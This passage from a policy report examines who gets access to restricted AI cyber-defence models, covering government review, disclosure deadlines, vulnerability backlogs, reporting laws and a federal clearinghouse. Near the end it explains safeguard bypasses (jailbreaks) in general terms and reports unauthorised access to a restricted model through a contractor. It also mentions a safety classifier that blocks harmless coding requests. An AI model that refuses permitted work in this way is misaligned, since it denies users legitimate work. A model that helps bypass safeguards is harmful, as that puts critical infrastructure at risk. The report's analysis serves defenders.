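2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The order puts the 30-day government review before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. A power company on the list may therefore wait while the government examines the model. The order does not specify how long partners should have the model before everyone else.

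The wait shortens defenders' lead over attackers, which was three months in the earlier example. If attackers start catching up as soon as the developer finishes the model, a full review would cut that lead to two months. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days, which would have eliminated the lead.

Section 2 of the order covers the operators that Glasswing mostly missed. It directs CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools include covered models only "where appropriate", so CISA could comply by offering ordinary software. The order also calls for officials to look for grant money, but this is for applicants who develop AI that finds flaws, so a rural hospital that wants to use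 such AI would need another source of funds.

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under that section but leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

The order gives organisations no legal claim to access, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. As Mondaq notes, it also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a community bank that the government leaves out has no published standard to cite.

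### How the government has used its role

OpenAI gave the first public example in late June, before the framework existed. It said it was limiting GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). OpenAI called this a short-term step. The Chinese business outlet Yicai described stronger control, reporting that officials had to approve each user individually (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). OpenAI's statement confirms only that the government knew who the users were.

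In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). According to Quartz (2026), developers would need federal approval before bringing partners into a launch, and the new Gold Eagle programme would handle the approvals. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, concludes that the government had taken the decision about access away from developers.

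The White House denied this. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The articles that contradict him all rely on CNBC's two sources, so their number adds little evidence. But according to its own terms, Anthropic reviews every application for its top access tier together with the government. The government therefore has real influence over the most dangerous uses, but its power over other users is still disputed.

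The framework has done little to settle which organisations get access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but would not reveal its contents. More than ten companies reviewed it at the White House on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish the framework or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026), and the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework, so the White House could publish the selection rules without helping attackers.

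The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, although the secrecy left outsiders unsure how membership worked. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. Most open-source developers had not been shown the rules in advance, and a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

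*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models are exempt from vetting. Once anyone can download a model, the government cannot choose who uses it. But the exemption means that a bank waiting for access to a closed model may face attackers who already have an open one.

More foreign organisations gained access during the autumn. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed NATO's communications agency, the EU cyber security agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of the company's cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry was using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. But these are public bodies in allied countries, and a foreign bank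 still has to apply for access itself.

### Should access be narrow?

Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in April that everyone was trying to get access to Mythos but that "it's right that access is limited for now", even though his own bank probably didn't have it. Britain's government had just told Anthropic's leaders that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any other model its institute had tested.

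The case for limiting access is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting someone misuse its account. With n organisations, the chance of at least one case is

1 − 0.999^n

If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for 50 organisations and 18% for 200. It is about 86% for the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September. The 0.1% is an invented figure. A developer that notices misuse can close the account, so a wide programme depends much more on monitoring than a narrow one does.

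Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, opposed the restrictions two days after Anthropic announced them. "Security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment", he wrote, and he warned against letting only a few companies understand such systems. IBM was not part of Glasswing at the time. CrowdStrike, a founding member, defended the arrangement and argued that developers should make models safe and security companies should govern how customers deploy them. Both companies sell security services and would benefit commercially from the approach they prefer.

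Thomas's argument comes from open-source software, where anyone who reads the code can find a mistake and fix it. The argument is less convincing for a model that finds mistakes in other people's code, because attackers could use the model before the owners had installed fixes. The argument is more convincing when applied to claims about the model. The British institute could test Anthropic's claims without a public release, and more independent testers could do the same.

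Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, wanted access that did not depend on "the cash and the headcount". Banks rely on open-source code whose maintainers have never had the budget of a large security team. If only rich organisations can search for flaws, this shared code may get the least attention. Glasswing's donations to open-source groups help, but they do not guarantee that a maintainer gets access to the model.

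Some of the president's allies also objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in June that limiting access to America's best models could undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race. His concern grew in July when Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open model that beat American models on some industry benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not show that Kimi K3 is as good as the American models at hacking.

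Sewing and Thomas disagree less if the restriction is temporary. Once attackers can download a comparable model, the restriction mainly keeps out small firms that want to defend themselves. A developer could commit to lifting restrictions on a model when a public model matches it in independent security tests. Each new generation would then have its own period of restricted access.

### Four ways to allocate access

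A developer that decides who gets access, as Anthropic did in April, can admit organisations quickly and keep the number small, which limits misuse. It also knows better than anyone what the model can do. But it may favour large customers, and it knows little about which obscure companies process payments for hundreds of banks. Small firms benefit mainly from the fixes that others make. The developer does not have to explain a refusal, so accountability is weak.

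A government can draw on intelligence about hostile states and criminals that no developer has. It can also require access for small hospitals and utilities, as the order suggests. However, officials can use the same power to reward allies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. A government should in principle be more accountable than a company, but voters and courts cannot judge a list they have never seen, and firms abroad have no vote in American elections.

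The third option is for sector regulators to nominate firms by systemic importance. Warsh did something similar when he asked for access on behalf of other institutions, but he could not compel anyone to agree. Regulators already know the security records of the firms they oversee, which should reduce misuse, and they answer to parliaments and courts. But their usual lists consist of large firms, so this method could widen the gap between large and small banks and, like Glasswing, concentrate dependence among the most important firms.

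Which organisations get access depends largely on how a regulator measures importance. Suppose it has one place left and can nominate either a bank with 3 million customers or a processor that handles payments for 400 small banks with 20,000 customers each. The processor reaches 8 million people through those banks, so it should get the place even if it is a much smaller company. The scan would protect the 400 banks only against flaws in the processor's software, and each would still have to check its own software.

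The fourth method is to admit anyone who passes verification, and Anthropic's three-tier programme and OpenAI's Daybreak come closest to it. It treats competitors most equally and covers the most small firms, but it also admits the most people who could misuse the model. Applicants can read the requirements in advance, which makes a refusal easier to challenge, but the developer still writes the requirements and can change them.

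A small firm also faces costs after it applies to the programme. In December OpenAI and Amazon Web Services offered eligible customers in essential services $50,000 each in credits for Daybreak models, up to $25 million in total, which is enough for 500 customers at the full amount. The credits expire on 31 March 2027 and do not pay for someone to fix the problems the models find.

| Who decides | Shared payments processor | Large bank | Small bank |
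|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gets in if the developer understands its role | Likely to be early, especially in the US | Probably waits and relies on others' fixes |
| Government | Strong candidate at home, uncertain abroad | Likely at home, uncertain abroad | Eligible in principle, but has no guaranteed place |
| Sector regulator | Should come first | Gets a place after key shared suppliers | Gains protection mainly through its suppliers |
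| Verification | Gets in for most defensive work, with extra review for the riskiest tests | Gets in and has staff to use the model | Gets in for basic work but may lack staff |

Fedwire is the closest real case to the first column, and its operator went at least three months without access to Mythos Preview. Letting the developer choose who got access worked well for several large banks during that time, but it left out a system they all use. A regulator would almost certainly have put Fedwire near the top of its list.

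No single method suits all three organisations. Verification works best for ordinary defensive tasks, where small banks most need access and the model adds little to what attackers can already do. For the most dangerous models and uses, developers should reserve early access for shared suppliers that sector regulators nominate. Governments could keep the power to block an applicant on security grounds, provided they give the applicant a reason and allow independent review.

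Published criteria would improve any of these methods. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, check these assessments. These checks would take time and resources, but many of the centres' staff already do similar work for the agencies involved.

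### The terms users accept

Organisations that get access must accept conditions beyond identity checks and monitoring. For a bank, the difficult issue is what happens to the data it sends, because a code scan can reveal its source code, network layout and the flaws it has not yet fixed.

Developers have a good reason to keep some of this data for a while. An attacker can divide an intrusion into small requests that each look harmless, and the developer may recognise the pattern only by comparing requests from several days. Deleting all the data immediately would destroy that evidence, but a store built up over months would be an attractive target for attackers.

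Suppose a bank finds 10 serious flaws a week with the model and takes six weeks to fix each one, so it has about 60 unfixed flaws at any time. A developer that deletes records after one week holds details of about 10 of them, but one that keeps records for six weeks or longer holds details of all 60. If 200 such banks used the model and the developer kept records that long, it would hold details of about 12,000 unfixed flaws. A theft from the developer could then expose many banks at once, even if each had protected its own network.

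Banks must also by law protect customers' data and check on their suppliers. A European bank may have to explain to its supervisor where the developer keeps the data and whether American authorities could demand it. Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality rules when a developer shares its model with the government, but it sets none for the data that trusted partners send to the developer.

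JPMorgan uses OpenAI's cyber models through Amazon's cloud service for penetration testing. A bank that already stores its code with Amazon may need to send less of it to a new company this way, but it should still find out whether Amazon, OpenAI or both keep a copy of its requests. The contract should also cover who can read the requests, how soon the supplier deletes them, whether it may train models on them, and how quickly it must tell the bank about a theft.

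A bank can lower the risk by removing passwords and customer records before a scan and by sending one part of a program at a time. However, scanning the parts separately can miss flaws that arise from how they work together. Large banks may be able to negotiate better terms instead. Small banks usually have to accept the standard contract, so a banking association could negotiate one set of terms for all its members, and supervisors could say in advance which data protections they expect.

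## Reporting and fixing the software flaws the model finds

An organisation with access to a restricted model can find flaws faster, but users of the software stay at risk until they install a fix. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that could forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. An attacker with a forged certificate could run a copy of a bank's website that customers could not tell from the real one. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each device remains vulnerable until someone updates it.

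### From the model's report to an installed fix

The usual way to handle such a flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency, the maker and the finder aim to publish simultaneously, so that users get clear information in time to act on it.

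The maker of open-source code is often a maintainer, meaning a volunteer or small team that looks after the project. The table shows what happens after Anthropic finds a flaw in such code.

| Step | Who knows about the flaw | Who has to tell whom | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports a possible flaw | Anthropic | Nobody | Thousands of other findings are waiting |
| An outside security firm checks it | Anthropic and the firm | The firm tells Anthropic | Too few skilled reviewers |
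| Private notice | The maintainer as well | Anthropic tells the maintainer, under its own policy | Nobody answers |
| Repair | The same people, and anyone the maintainer asks for help | Usually nobody, unless attackers are using the flaw | Too few volunteers |
| Publication | Everyone, including attackers | The maintainer decides whether to issue a notice | The fix appears without a notice |
| Installation | Users who follow the notices | Depends on the sector | Users do not know they have the software |

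In the second step, one of six outside firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer, according to the public dashboard of Anthropic's open-source findings (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sends other findings directly, without this check, including to maintainers who ask for them that way. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, chose this early on. Anthropic recounts that while its staff were checking their first Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked for everything in bulk. Mozilla has paid engineers who can sort through that many findings, but a volunteer with another job usually can't.

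A flaw that has been fixed can still put banks at risk if no one publishes a notice about it. A published flaw normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue and lets a bank match it to its software inventory. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish a notice, and some release a fix without one. A bank that ranks patches by their catalogue entries may then postpone an important update, while attackers can still learn about the flaw from the patch.

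### Ninety days, and soon thirty

Software makers customarily have 90 days from the private notice to fix a flaw. Under the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days, users get another 30 days to install the fix if the maker finishes in time. The 90 days drop to 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic has followed a similar policy, with 90 days for the repair and about 45 days between a patch and the release of full technical details.

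A disclosure deadline presses software makers to fix flaws they would otherwise leave open. But a 90-day deadline is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), Anthropic said on 16 November that disclosure rules had assumed this, and also that fixes move at human speed, but that "neither assumption holds today".

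For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix those of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details. Google is shortening its deadline more slowly, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

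OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default and usually requires the consent of the software's maker before publication. A maker that ignores a report therefore faces less pressure from OpenAI than it would from Anthropic, but a slow, honest maker also runs less risk that OpenAI will publish a flaw before the fix is ready.

Thirty days is very short for industrial equipment. The water plant in the earlier example installed its new firmware on day 160, so publishing the flaw on day 30 would have given attackers the details four months before the plant was patched. Anthropic says it will work out a timeline with the makers of software that is hard to update, including software for critical infrastructure. The plant's safety would then depend on an arrangement between Anthropic and the controller's maker, and the plant's operators may never hear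 about it.

The deadlines also leave two gaps. Each deadline starts when the maintainer receives the report, so a flaw that Anthropic has found but not yet reported has no deadline. The policy covers only flaws that Anthropic itself finds, not those found by its partners or those that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products.

Anthropic has not always published flaws by the 90-day deadline. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past the deadline and still unpublished. In November Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had passed the deadline. The extra time helps overloaded maintainers, but it means users can't rely on learning about an unfixed flaw after 90 days.

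### How many flaws people have found and fixed

Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic and its partners. By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total, and no outside body had confirmed the 10,000 figure.

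The reported total rose steeply in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of them have been rated high or critical so far. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could easily be too high, because partners who found many flaws may have been more willing to answer.

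The open-source scanning accounts for only about 4% of these flaws, but it is the part outsiders can follow. The May count of reports and patches comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quotes the dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 | 37,966 |
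| Independently checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. The May figures for checked and confirmed flaws include only those the model had rated high or critical, and Anthropic checked a few of these itself. The reported flaws in both columns include unchecked ones that Anthropic sent directly, 3,225 of them by November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total of reported flaws fell from October to November because many turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's other findings.

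Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog still grew. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported an average of about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic may miss some patches that maintainers release without a notice. Some of the unchecked findings will also turn out to be harmless. In May Anthropic gave a much more encouraging average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. However, that average can include only flaws that someone has already patched, which are likely to be the easier ones. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

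Other flaws have been confirmed but not yet reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and maintainers had received reports on 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many remain unreported because it and its partners lack capacity. In May, it put the number of serious unreported flaws at 827.

### Independent checks and maintainers' accounts

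In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of how few flaws had patches. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details.

Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this problem. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to check whether the text has changed. A matching code proves that Anthropic had already written the description when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

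About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. The ledger also contained 245 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, more than it had marked as fixed. Garrity therefore doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that over 91% of checked findings were real.

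The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description or learns that someone else had already reported the flaw. But Anthropic's measure is generous, because it counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. A maintainer may find the reports much less useful than the percentage suggests. When Mythos examined curl, a widely used data transfer tool, lead developer Daniel Stenberg received five findings. Three were wrong, one was a bug without security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability.

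The model also seems to overrate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's figures from May, reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. Overrating can leave a dangerous flaw waiting in the queue behind less serious ones.

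Other maintainers are happier with the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another cryptography library, called early AI reports "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a working exploit helps most because an engineer can verify the flaw immediately. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes him in its coverage of OSS Scanner, which sends findings that no human has reviewed to maintainers who sign up. Testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and rejected only one as invalid, although 11 were duplicates.

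The experiences of curl and OpenSSL don't contradict each other, because results depend on the code, the model version and how the finder writes the report. They also suggest that even good reports don't solve the shortage of people to handle them. Anthropic recommends OSS Scanner only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. In the spring, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

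### A backlog of 10,000 findings

Suppose a model reports 10,000 flaws at once, and the people who check and fix them can handle 250 a week. After 13 weeks, roughly the customary 90 days, the number still waiting is

10,000 − 13 × 250 = 6,750

Clearing the whole list takes 40 weeks if the model finds nothing new. If it adds 100 findings a week, the backlog shrinks by 150 a week and takes 67 weeks to clear. If it adds 250 or more a week, the backlog never shrinks.

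Sorting the flaws by severity helps. In May, the model rated about 27% of its open-source findings high or critical. At that rate, about 2,700 of the flaws here would be high or critical, and a team that started with them would finish in 11 weeks, within the 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, the team would finish only about 1,070 and leave about 1,630 serious flaws open.

Anthropic agrees on a pace with each project before it sends large numbers of findings, so the queue sits with Anthropic instead of the maintainer. This makes the software no safer, and other people can find the same flaws in the meantime. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. An attacker who found one of those flaws first would have kept it secret.

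Adding reviewers alone would move the backlog to the maintainers, who have to write the patches. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that a strategy of finding and disclosing flaws is likely to fail if it ignores whether projects can respond. Security reports to curl had already doubled in a year. Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. A bank that depends on an open-source library could therefore do more for its own security by lending the project an engineer for a month than by running another scan.

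### Why a flaw may go unreported

People who know about a flaw sometimes have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a bank uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw in payment software that 300 other banks also use. The bank can isolate its own copy the same day, but the other banks can do nothing until someone tells them or the software's maker.

Confidentiality terms may stop the bank from telling them. Anthropic's first agreements with Glasswing partners included confidentiality protections, which the company says partners had asked for. Quartz reports that on 18 May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.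 Anthropic adapted the terms that month, and partners may now share findings with other companies, authorities, the media and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, but the change does not oblige them to do so.

The bank's lawyers may advise against reporting a flaw to an authority, because the report is written proof that the bank knew about the flaw on a certain date. If attackers use the flaw two months later, customers can cite the report in court, and a supervisor can ask why the bank was still exposed. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a similar warning from a cybersecurity lawyer about reporting flaws to the US government.

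In other cases, nobody is left to receive the report. A company that made a controller in 2005 may have closed, or the only maintainer of a small library may have stopped answering email. Anthropic's policy is to publish such a flaw when the deadline expires. Users then learn that they need to isolate or replace the equipment, but attackers learn about the flaw on the same day and may act first.

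Governments may also want to keep a flaw secret, because their intelligence services can use it to break into foreign systems. Since 2017 the United States has had a published procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh this use against the benefit of telling the software's maker. The software's users take no part in the decision, and most never learn of it.

### Who has to report a flaw

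Laws in Europe and the United States deal mainly with attacks and outages. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a duty to report flaws. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of hardware and software on the EU market to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA.

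The Act requires a product's maker to report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it to get into a system without the owner's permission. An exploit that Mythos builds in a test does not count. If the model finds a critical flaw in a payment terminal and nobody has used it in an attack yet, the Act doesn't require the terminal's maker to report it to the authorities. Anthropic has no duty under this rule either, because it did not make the terminal. Anyone may report such a flaw voluntarily.

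| Rule | Who has to report | What triggers the duty | Flaw that nobody has exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of digital products | Active exploitation, or a severe security incident | Voluntary |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | A major technology-related incident | Voluntary, if it amounts to a significant cyber threat |
| Bank incident rule (US) | Banks, within 36 hours | An incident that causes actual harm and serious disruption, or is reasonably likely to disrupt | No duty |
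| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (US) | Operators that CISA's rules cover, within 72 hours | A substantial cyber incident | No duty |

The 2022 US law on critical infrastructure excludes from its reporting requirement events that threaten a system without harming it. DORA requires financial firms to plan how they would tell customers and the public about major incidents or vulnerabilities, but it lets them decide whether to tell their supervisors about significant threats. Under DORA, a European bank with 40 serious unpatched flaws must manage them, and its supervisor can ask about them, but the bank does not have to report them on its own initiative.

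Some narrower rules go further. American makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 10 working days when they correct a device to reduce a risk to health, which can include a security fix. NERC's grid standards require power companies to address suppliers' disclosure of known flaws when buying products, although a supplier can refuse the terms. China goes furthest and has, since September 2021, required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, even if no one has exploited them.

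As of December 2026, no general law in the EU or the United States requires the developer of a restricted model, or a bank that uses it, to report a serious flaw that nobody has exploited. This will partly change in the EU on 11 December 2027, when the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, such as an open-source library, will then have to tell whoever maintains the component. This duty will cover many flaws that manufacturers find with restricted models, but not a flaw that a bank finds in a library it uses in its own software, because the bank does not sell that software.

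A wider reporting duty could make things worse if it applied to every finding. Anthropic's open-source scans alone had produced almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and an authority receiving them all would face the same backlog as the maintainers. A more useful rule would cover only confirmed, serious flaws in software that critical infrastructure relies on, and only if no fix exists after, say, 30 days. Supervisors would then learn of the cases where private disclosure has stalled.

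### Gold Eagle

The United States has built a voluntary channel instead. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse has to coordinate scans to avoid duplication, check which flaws are real, and decide which repairs come first. The deadline was 2 July, and the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers.

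The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. In August CISA and the Treasury released the software that screens reports. It takes in reports, helps check them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, the system the agency already used to coordinate disclosure. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) says that anyone can report a flaw anonymously, and advises companies to decide beforehand who may report and when to involve their lawyers.

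Experts told Geller in August that the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* notes that its effect depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages that trust by protecting companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share threat information. But National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) pointed out in July that the Act's core protections ran only until 30 September 2026. Before a bank reports anything, its lawyers need to know whether Congress has extended those protections, and making them permanent would help Gold Eagle more than better software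 would.

### A central register and the danger of theft

A central register could solve problems that no single company can. If three banks used the same model and found the same flaw, the software's maintainer would get one report instead of three. An official who saw that a water controller and a payment server contained the same faulty library could warn both sectors. A register could also reveal flaws in abandoned software, which governments might pay someone to fix.

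The consultancy Luta Security warns that a central collection of unpatched flaws is "a convenient target". A thief could use the stolen flaws to attack thousands of organisations. Something similar happened in 2017, when hackers published a Windows exploit that the NSA had kept for its own use. Criminals built it into the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

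Valsorda (2026), who maintains open-source cryptography software, argues that secrecy matters much less than it used to, because attackers can ask their own AI models to find the same flaws. He also says that the hard part is now working out which possible flaws are real, and that attackers probably have this problem too. A stolen register of confirmed flaws would therefore still help them, because that work would already be done. Outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 of Anthropic's 37,966 open-source findings by November, and a thief would find those much more useful than the full list.

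A foreign bank, or an American company with customers abroad, may not want to report a flaw to the clearinghouse if an intelligence agency could keep the flaw secret and use it for espionage. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director on the clearinghouse, and section 2(d) sets no limit on what the agency may do with a flaw it learns about there. A public rule that Gold Eagle must pass every confirmed flaw to the software's maker within a few days, and that no agency may delay this, would remove much of the worry.

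The register could also hold less information. Since 2025, about a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero has published which product is affected, when the maker was told and when the deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Such a register would let supervisors see which makers are late, while a thief would learn only which products have flaws. This would still help an attacker with a good model, so only supervisors should see the list for power and water equipment.

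A clearinghouse can't identify duplicates from such a short entry, or from a hash like those in Anthropic's ledger, because two differently worded descriptions of the same flaw produce different hashes. It has to read the details to compare them, but it doesn't have to keep them. As with the scan data that developers hold, deleting the details soon leaves less for a thief to take, though the clearinghouse will then miss some duplicates that arrive later. Keeping the details for months would be hard to justify before Gold Eagle has published how many flaws it receives, how many are duplicates and how quickly makers fix them.

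## Reporting failures of the model and its developer

A bank that scans its software with a restricted model learns very little about the model itself. The model runs on the developer's computers or in a cloud, where other customers, contractors and testers also use it. If something goes wrong there, the bank finds out only if someone tells it. In 2026, outsiders often waited months to be told.

### What a bank or grid operator cannot see

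A safeguard bypass, also called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A researcher, customer or attacker discovers it first, and the developer may then notice it through monitoring or hear about it from the researcher. A bank is unlikely to find it in the catalogue of software flaws it checks every day, and OpenAI excludes bypasses from its policy on assigning CVE numbers. If the bank knew that attackers could get a public model to write exploits, it could patch its internet-facing systems within days and put off less urgent work. A grid operator can rarely patch that fast, but it could cut remote connections to its control systems until the developer had blocked the bypass.

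Even the developer can fail to notice that a model has been stolen or used without authorisation. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for attacks, and reportedly still had access on 23 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

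The group did no known damage, but criminals in the same position would have had the model months before most banks. A bank that knew this would stop relying on its lead over attackers and immediately search its network for intruders and isolate old systems. A grid operator would isolate its oldest controllers just as quickly.

The developer is also the first to know about changes it makes to the model's behaviour. In June Anthropic announced that it had trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users see a notice when the classifier blocks something, but they get no such notice if a model finds fewer flaws after an update. If the bank knew about the update, it could repeat its test with 40 known flaws. If the model then found 26 of them instead of 32, the bank would recheck recent code with another tool. A grid operator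 that knew about the update would test the new version before using it in its control room.

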